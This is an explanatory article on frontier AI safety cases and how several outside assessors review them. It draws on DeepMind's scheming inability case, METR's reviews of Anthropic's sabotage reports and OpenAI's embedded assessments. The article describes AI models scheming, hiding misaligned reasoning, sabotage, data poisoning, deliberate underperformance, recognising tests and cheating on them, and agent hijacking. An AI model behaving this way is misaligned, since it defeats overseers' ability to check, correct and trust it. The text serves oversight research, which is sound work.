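# Joint review of a frontier AI model's safety case by several assessors

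## What is a safety case, and what does an assessor do with it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have long written them, and since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer normally prepares the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An assessor who had no part in writing the case then judges whether the argument and evidence support its conclusion. The assessor may be a person, a team or an AI system. A board of directors or a regulator uses the assessment to decide what to do.

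A safety case can have several assessors, and they will not always agree. Joint review makes use of their disagreements. Each assessor judges the same case alone, and then all of them work through a shared list of the points in dispute. As of late 2026, public documents show a few outside reviews of particular frontier AI models, but no established procedure of this exact kind. Courts and expert panels have longer experience with similar problems.

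### Where the practice comes from

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of safety cases to criticism of design rules, which sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally followed for assurance. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the habit of organising it around claims and evidence to the 1990s. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers in these older industries start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they scrap the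 system. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly argued after training that the finished model lacks dangerous abilities. An assessor of a frontier AI case should therefore expect plenty of test results and little about how design decisions made the model safer.

### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, scope, arguments and evidence. The objectives define what "safe enough" means. In their illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope specifies which model the case covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long. A safety case needs an argument for why the evidence shows that the system is safe, so test results or a list of good practices that the developer followed are not enough on their own. The burden of proof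 lies with the developer, so readers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

The argument is usually drawn as a tree. The root is the top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to establish. The sub-claims below it branch into further sub-claims, and the branches end in evidence. An argument step is the reasoning that leads from one level to the level above. Bloomfield and Rushby want these steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true as well. This standard is demanding, and it is mostly useful for exposing unstated assumptions. For example, "The model failed the tests, so it lacks the ability" is not deductive. To make it deductive, the author has to add the claim that any model with the ability would have passed, which an assessor can then challenge directly.

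### A running example: could Gemini 2.5 Pro cause severe harm by scheming?

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three ways to argue that a model is safe: it lacks the ability to do harm (an inability argument), it has the ability but controls stop it, or it has the ability but people can trust it not to use it. DeepMind presented an inability argument. Six outside reviewers later worked through it, and their account in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives its structure:

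- Top-level claim: in the stated deployment, inside the company, the model could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.
  - Requirement branch: to cause severe harm there, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic situational awareness.
    - For stealth, DeepMind reasoned from human staff. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.
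    - For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus in the literature.
  - Test branch: the model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
    - For stealth, the test tasks reflect the ability that real scheming would take, and the model does worse on them than humans.
    - For situational awareness, a model that fails the tasks lacks the basic ability, and this model fails them.

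Stealth here means acting without the overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about oneself and one's deployment, and being able to use them.

Write H for severe harm, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient situational awareness. The argument then runs:

1. If H, then S and A.
2. Not S, or not A.
3. Therefore, not H.

This argument is valid, because if harm would need both abilities, lacking either one rules it out. The "or" in line 2 means that a convincing failure on either set of tests is enough, but it also makes the argument depend heavily on line 1. If an assessor believes that stealth alone would suffice for severe harm, the tests of situational awareness no longer help, and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks stealth. If either ability alone would suffice, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both.

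The case is a good example because it lays out its structure explicitly, unlike most public safety justifications. It no longer applies to current models, since DeepMind extended it only to immediate successors within four months. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubt that inability arguments will remain viable for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

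### Defeaters, counter-cases and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in the case. "I am not convinced" is not one. DeepMind listed about ten against its own argument, and they fit the three types in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false: a model with superhuman coding skill might do harm that its overseers fail to understand, with no need for great stealth. An undermining defeater goes after the evidence, as when DeepMind conceded that it had compared the model with very few human testers and that their results were noisy. An undercutting defeater leaves claim and evidence standing and breaks the link between them. DeepMind's stealth tasks take place in settings very unlike real code or research sabotage, so a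 model could fail the tasks and still manage the sabotage. (Usage varies. Bloomfield and Rushby count inadequate evidence as undercutting too.)

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal to express confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, so 8|10 means that eight of ten are resolved. This count gives a trivial defeater the same weight as a fatal one, and an author can improve the score by inventing defeaters that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) partly addresses these problems by proposing a written record of each defeater's severity, the assumptions behind it and the reasons for including or dismissing it. Dismissals need this record most, because a later reviewer could not audit them without it.

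A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby originally used the term more strictly, for an argument that the opposite of the top-level claim is true, but an assessor seldom needs to go that far. The outside reviewers of the DeepMind case built one counter-case against its reliance on human oversight, arguing in part that AI systems can produce more output than people can realistically check. They did not try to show that severe harm would occur. An assessor may need only one strong defeater, whereas the developer needs every claim that the conclusion depends on to hold.

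A residual doubt is a defeater that nobody has removed and whose risk someone must explicitly accept. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that people know about these doubts, examine them and make a conscious decision about each, but they do not ask for certainty. In the DeepMind case, one residual doubt is that economic pressure could lead a developer to oversee its AI systems less strictly than its staff. DeepMind named this doubt and said that the case would still hold in the near future. It neither estimated the risk nor explained why the risk was acceptable, so it left the doubt open without explicitly accepting the risk.

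### Why authors go easy on their own case

Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion and builds support for it, so they tend to read ambiguous findings as favorable. Safety engineers worry a good deal about this confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, lists it among their main problems. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept it as a credible objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce.

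At worst, a safety case becomes a document that nobody uses to find danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft in 2006, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". His verdict, quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), was that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

An inability case adds a further temptation to accept results uncritically, because the developer needs the model to fail the tests. A task that is badly set up, or too hard for reasons unrelated to scheming, produces the same failure as a real lack of ability, so the result gives the case's author no reason to check the task. Commercial interest adds to this bias, which would exist without it. The usual defence is to use outside assessors. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this a good defence, but note that assessors are typically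 involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end.

### The assessor's three tasks

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes four perspectives on confidence in a case: logical soundness, probabilistic assessment, examination by challenge, and residual risks. Challenge is part of everything an assessor does, which leaves three distinct tasks: checking the logic, weighing the evidence, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

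To check the logic, an assessor asks whether the argument is valid, meaning that its steps follow from one another. A valid argument is also sound if each step has enough justification for a reader to accept it as true. DeepMind's argument is valid, at least in the bare form above, but assessors can still disagree about what its claims cover. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues hold that the case is really a control case, because the requirement branch depends on oversight inside DeepMind, and a customer who acquires the model does not acquire the oversight. Someone who reads the claim as applying only inside DeepMind need not see this as a problem. The two sides could agree about every test result, and DeepMind could settle much of their disagreement by rewording the claim.

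Weighing the evidence means asking how much a result should move a reader. It is not enough that the result fits the claim. It must fit the claim better than it fits the claim's negation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures that make this comparison, among them one by Kemeny and Oppenheim. For a claim c and evidence e it is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The value is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

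In an invented example, a model fails a concealment task, and two competent assessors disagree about how strongly this supports the claim that it lacks stealth. Both think failure is 95% likely if the model lacks stealth. One thinks a stealthy model would fail only 10% of the time, which gives a measure of 0.81, or strong support. The other suspects that a stealthy model would fail 60% of the time, because the task also demands long-range planning or because the model might underperform on purpose, which gives 0.23. They differ only over how likely a stealthy model is to fail, which a better test could help to estimate. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to figures like these, which seems wise given how subjective the inputs are.

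Doubts also accumulate across a case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). Separate arguments for the same conclusion can raise confidence in it. If an assessor were 90% sure that Gemini lacked stealth and, independently, 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, the chance that it lacked at least one would be 99%. But that independence is doubtful. DeepMind noted that deliberate underperformance by the model, or poor technique in drawing out its abilities, could spoil both sets of tests. An error common to both would remove much of the benefit of having two.

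No further test of the model will settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The DeepMind case does not define "severe harm", and DeepMind researchers wrote in other work that society, not the company, should set the threshold. The outside reviewers needed one to proceed, so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues remark that many customers would find harm well short of a billion dollars unacceptable. Two assessors could therefore accept the logic, give the evidence the same weight and still reach opposite verdicts because one is considering a national catastrophe and the other harm to a factory. They need a decision from someone with the authority to accept the risk.

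A verdict of "adequate" or "inadequate" does not show the assessor's reasons. Two assessors may reject a case for entirely different reasons, and two who reach opposite verdicts may disagree on a single crux, a question whose answer would change an assessor's verdict. Whether anyone finds this out depends on how the assessors work. In sequential review, they work one after another, and later assessors see earlier conclusions. In parallel review, they work at the same time without comparing findings, on the same material or on separate parts of it. In joint review, they first judge the same case separately and then examine their disagreements together.

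## How have outside assessors reviewed frontier models so far?

In most outside work on frontier models, a team gets access to a model, runs its own tests and reports the results. Far fewer assessors have judged whether a developer's written argument holds. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has done so several times, mostly as the only outside assessor. When a developer has brought in several assessors at once, it has usually given each a different question.

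### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one, and its top-level claim is that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic considered nine pathways to harm, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It also made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

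METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the review worked. Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft on 20 August 2025, and METR assessed the version it received on 26 October. The team saw the unredacted report, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 did not reach its threshold for dangerous autonomy. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel.

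METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way meant to silently weaken a dangerous ability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it wrote the review. METR found no substantial inconsistency in that interview, though a single interview is weak evidence that a whole company's answers are accurate.

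The checklist was still worth sending because it gave METR an answer to follow up on that was missing from the published text. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may keep the intentions but stop writing them down, and its reasoning would then look innocent even if the model was not. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

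METR sorts its objections by how much they matter to the conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on some claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion. Critical issues are therefore close to cruxes, and METR found none in 2025. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others by then.

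METR had three remaining significant issues with the case. It thought Opus 4 could pursue misaligned goals with little or no written reasoning, so a chain of thought that showed no such goals was weaker evidence than Anthropic took it to be. The model might also recognise that it was being tested without writing this down, which would undermine the alignment assessment that much of the case relied on. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. Poisoning training data, for example, might be fairly easy if nobody takes precautions against it. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of this one.

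The review of Claude Opus 4.6 went faster. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received Anthropic's report on 11 February 2026 and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR had an updated review ready the next day. In those three weeks, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.

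METR had two main disagreements with Anthropic. One was again about the alignment assessment. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment, and METR marked itself "uncertain" on this claim. METR now had more reason for concern. It had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tests, against five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, though it warns that it did not check the two models in the same way. It also expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial.

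The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them but could not say how much.

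METR still agreed with Anthropic's top-level claim, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model would not have that evidence. Whether the risk is low is therefore a separate question from whether the safety case shows that it is low, and METR's agreement is firmer on the first. Assessors reviewing a case together would need to agree on which question they are answering, or some of their disagreements would arise only because they were answering different ones.

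METR softened some of its objections because of information that the public cannot see. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had checked that the unscanned environments looked no worse than the rest, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. In another case, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's performance on those tasks, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems.

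METR published two versions of the review and listed the issues it removed between them: two significant, six minor, and one that had already been mostly resolved in private correspondence. With this record, other assessors can see which objections METR once held and judge whether Anthropic's revisions answer them.

Anthropic had some control over what METR could publish. In 2025, Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and asked for no changes. In 2026 it could also veto publication, although METR could say publicly that a review was under way. METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR wants future agreements to cover only redactions.

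METR then reviewed a different Anthropic argument that spring, about the risk that AI systems automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), one of METR's objections was again that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before fully automating it. The objection to surveys may well be right, but it does not count as a second opinion because the same assessor raised it both times.

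The same limit applies to a broader exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Having one assessor makes the four companies easier to compare, but METR could miss the same kinds of problems at all of them.

For both sabotage reports, METR received a draft review from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that did its own review. In 2025 Anthropic also let METR talk with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, about what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4. These exchanges gave METR more evidence, but they were not joint review. In 2025 METR received the internal team's draft shortly after starting its own review, so its later agreement with that team is not fully independent.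 METR's reviews list its disagreements with Anthropic in detail, but not those with the internal reviewers.

### Six reviewers of a public document

Six outside reviewers assessed DeepMind's scheming case, more people than METR's exercises seem to have needed, but they had hardly any access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that each worked on it for about one day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. They worked from published documents, though DeepMind clarified the intent of the top-level claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

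This left them unsure about basic facts, such as whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. METR could have asked Anthropic such questions in a Slack message. However, the DeepMind reviewers relied on no private evidence that their readers would have to take on trust.

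Their order of work is more relevant to joint review than their level of access:

1. After background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and noted concerns.
2. The team analysed the scope and purpose of the case, checked its structure and logic, and built a model of the system that the case covers.
3. They brainstormed pathways to severe harm as a group and worked out four of them in detail.
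4. They split up to weigh the evidence, search the literature and look for counterclaims.
5. They brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

For part of the logical check, two reviewers each examined every element of one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. They recorded the results as a list of defeaters attached to the relevant points in DeepMind's argument. This gives each branch a second look with little extra effort, but the second reader starts from the first reader's findings and may be less likely to notice what the first reader missed.

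Two reviewers also tried to weigh the evidence with confirmation theory, the approach behind the Kemeny and Oppenheim measure. They found that this made them look at the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. They recommend it only if time permits.

This review is the closest public example of joint review, because the six reviewers read the case separately before they worked on it together. They read it separately to collect concerns, and the steps they describe do not include separate verdicts or a stage for working through disagreements. The paper reports what the team found, but not whether, say, two of the six thought the case was adequate despite its flaws. This omission matters to a decision-maker because a unanimous team's findings would be quite different evidence from a divided team's.

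### Two organisations inside OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer's organisation, with access to its internal systems or staff. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, piloted one at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, not a complete safety case. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that never left the building.

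OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had no right to disclose the redacted information on their own. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Their conclusions covered the monitoring system only as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, and they had not verified the fixes that OpenAI later reported.

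Here two assessors from different organisations examined the same system at the same time, which is rare, and wrote a joint report. A joint report is easier to act on than two conflicting ones, but it does not record what each researcher thought before they compared notes. If one talked the other out of a serious objection, the people relying on the report would want to know why.

### Four embedded assessors, each with its own question

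In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their remits, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also outlines, are mostly separate:

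| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings show about problems during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
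| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed; in a separate assessment, OpenAI's monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; the monitor assessment has only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | Six weeks from early December 2026; no payment; public results on released models only |

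Apollo's task is the closest to reviewing a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model undermining its own alignment and controls or those of its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the same four areas. An assessor could draw the four claims as the second level of an argument tree, under a top-level claim that OpenAI's models are not subverting its controls.

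Goodfire's role is further from independent assessment. Its researchers will analyse training runs mainly for the benefit of the people running them, which Mowshowitz says looks a lot like contract work. This may well make the models safer, but someone who helps debug a training run is not well placed to judge it afterwards, for much the same reason that authors go easy on their own safety case.

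OpenAI gave each assessor a different question, but the answers depend on one another. If Apollo found no sign of subversion in OpenAI's evaluation results, but Transluce found that those evaluations are poor at catching deception, Apollo's result would mean much less. METR might also find misbehaviour in the training run that both had missed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in some detail, but they include no step for comparing its findings with those of the other three assessors.

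The schedule and the confidentiality rules would also make comparison harder. Transluce's six weeks will end well before a four-month assessment that starts at about the same time. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If these terms also restrict what assessors can show one another, two assessors could disagree because they have seen different evidence and be unable to discover that this is the reason.

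The Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, could in principle put some of the assessors' findings together. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can raise disputes with it. If the committee also received the other assessors' full reports, it could look for conflicts between them. But it would be doing so after the assessors had finished, when it is harder to run another test.

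OpenAI's pilot is also narrower than what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's and expects a fuller assessment in early 2027. Anthropic made the original pledge, but TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice.

### Other ways of using several assessors

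Dividing the work among outside teams was already normal before the embedded pilots. For the release of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception, wet-lab planning and offensive cybersecurity, among other areas. Each team used its own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. This division makes good use of specialists, since an expert in laboratory biology may know little about hacking. But if only one team examines a question, no other team has done the work needed to dispute its answer.

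Government testers have also focused on particular weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf. The team first thought attackers could not exploit them, but after further analysis it combined them with a method for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An assessor's first judgment can therefore be wrong in the developer's favour. Here the team corrected its own mistake, but nobody else had been asked to check its work.

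In another 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for tendencies such as sycophancy and self-preservation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI released its own in parallel. Because each company examined the other's models, readers could not check one set of findings against the other, as they could with two reviews of the same safety case.

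For the 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had outside experts separately grade AI companies on their safety practices, then averaged the grades. The experts reviewed the same material in parallel, but they assessed whole companies rather than a safety case. Averaging also hides disagreement. A B and a D average to a C, the same as two Cs, but the split may mean that one expert knows something the other does not.

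Neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires several assessors to examine the same safety case and compare their findings. The EU code, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent external evaluation of models that pose systemic risk. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe, and for developers who search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. The California law requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any. OpenAI links its embedded pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. ITPro reports that OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls in that agreement.

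Assessors therefore mostly work in parallel, each on a separate part. Sometimes they work in sequence, as when METR read the internal team's draft before finishing its own review. The DeepMind reviewers and the METR and Redwood pilot show that outside assessors can work together on the same material, and METR already uses severity labels to separate objections that could change a conclusion from those that could not. But no developer or assessor has publicly described a review in which assessors recorded separate verdicts on one frontier safety case and then used a list of their disagreements to decide what to examine next.

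## What is lost when assessors work one after another?

Having several assessors work in sequence is an obvious arrangement, and it has real advantages. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind:

1. The developer puts together a writing team with varied backgrounds. For a case about cyber misuse, it would include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI.
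2. The team regularly attacks its own argument and records the weaknesses as defeaters. One technique is to suppose that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was.
3. Internal challengers, who know the subject but did not help to build the case, look for defeaters that the team missed.
4. Third parties, such as testing organisations, government agencies or independent researchers, do the same.

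The authors revise the case after each round of criticism and record defeaters they cannot readily fix as residual doubts. The idea is that authors and challengers are biased in opposite directions, so their biases at least partly correct each other. To show what outsiders can add, Barrett and colleagues cite a review that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved partly attributed the discovery to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

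The main merit of sequential review is that authors repair faults between rounds. Outside experts are scarce, and it would be wasteful for one to spend a day on a mislabelled test result that a colleague of the authors could have caught. Later assessors also don't have to repeat earlier work, so they can focus on harder questions.

But repairs also remove information. Suppose the internal challengers find twelve errors in the test data and the authors correct them all. An outsider who sees only the corrected case may trust it more than someone who saw the errors, even though finding twelve errors suggests that others remain. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should only restore the earlier level of confidence or raise confidence above that level. To form a view on this, the outsider needs the record of what earlier challengers found, but reading it first may influence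 the outsider's own judgment.

### Anchoring and information cascades

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or judgment one sees. In the earlier example, two assessors disagreed about how often a stealthy model would fail a concealment task. Suppose the first assessor says 10%. The second, who would have said 60% working alone, reads the first report, adjusts upwards from 10%, and stops at 20%. The second assessor now sees fairly strong support for the claim that the model lacks stealth (0.65 instead of 0.23 on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure). The two reports appear to agree, so nobody learns that the assessors would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

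Anchoring is a bias, but an earlier verdict can mislead rational people too. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe information cascades, in which it makes sense for people to follow those who went before, whatever their own information suggests. One of their examples is a paper submitted to one journal after another. A referee who knows that another journal has rejected it has a good reason to lean towards rejection. A third referee who knows of two rejections has an even better reason, though the second referee may have done little more than copy the first.

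### How often would a chain of assessors be wrong?

The simplest version of their model is easy to apply to safety cases. Suppose a case is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and each assessor's private judgment is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The assessors give their verdicts in a known order. Each one sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them, then gives whichever verdict is more likely to be right, tossing a coin if both verdicts are equally likely.

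The first assessor has only a private judgment to go on, so the first verdict is right with probability 0.7. The second assessor gives the same verdict if their own judgment agrees with it. If it disagrees, the two judgments cancel out and the second assessor tosses a coin. This gives three possible results:

- Both verdicts are right: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595.
- Both verdicts are wrong: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.
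- The verdicts differ: 1 − 0.595 − 0.195 = 0.21.

Now suppose that the first two verdicts match, and the third assessor privately disagrees with them. The probability that the matching verdicts are right is then

(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57.

This is above one half, so the third assessor should follow them. The third verdict therefore gives no information about what the third assessor thought. The fourth assessor and everyone after are in the same position as the third.

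If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third assessor is in the same position as the first. This repeats with each new pair of assessors until a pair agrees. The chance that neither of the first two pairs agrees is only 0.21 × 0.21, or about 4%. A long sequence therefore settles on the wrong verdict with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. A single assessor would be wrong 30% of the time, so adding all the others reduces the error rate by only about five percentage points.

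Five assessors who work separately and take a majority vote do better. They go wrong if at most two of them are right:

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16.

Even three separate assessors would be wrong only about 22% of the time, which beats an endless sequence.

The difference is much larger when the verdict is unanimous. Five assessors working in sequence all agree 79% of the time, because the last three follow the first two whenever those agree, and the unanimous verdict is wrong 25% of the time. Five assessors working separately all agree only 17% of the time, but are then wrong only about 1.4% of the time. A board that receives five matching verdicts therefore needs to know whether the assessors worked in sequence or separately to judge how reliable the agreement is.

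Putting the best assessor first makes matters worse. If the first assessor is right 71% of the time and each later one 70%, they should all defer to the first every time, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better to have the least accurate people go first, or to hide the first few decisions until all of them have been made.

The most important assumption is that later assessors see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. If they could see all the earlier evidence, each assessor's private judgment would add to it, and enough contrary evidence would eventually overturn a wrong verdict. Real assessors write reports, so the 25% figure probably overstates the danger for most reviews. But reports do not always contain the evidence. METR softened some of its objections to Anthropic's sabotage reports because of confidential information,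 and a later assessor without the same access would have to take those judgments on trust. The 16% figure for a majority of five separate assessors assumes that their errors are independent, so it is too low if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### What happened when the FDA stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, committee members generally voted aloud, one at a time, explaining each vote as they cast it. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted at the same time, mostly with electronic buttons, and given their reasons afterwards.

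The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains the change. The agency worried that earlier votes might sway later ones, perhaps subconsciously, and that a passionate audience might add to the pressure. It also worried that remarks during the vote could change how members understood the question, so that they would not all be answering the same question.

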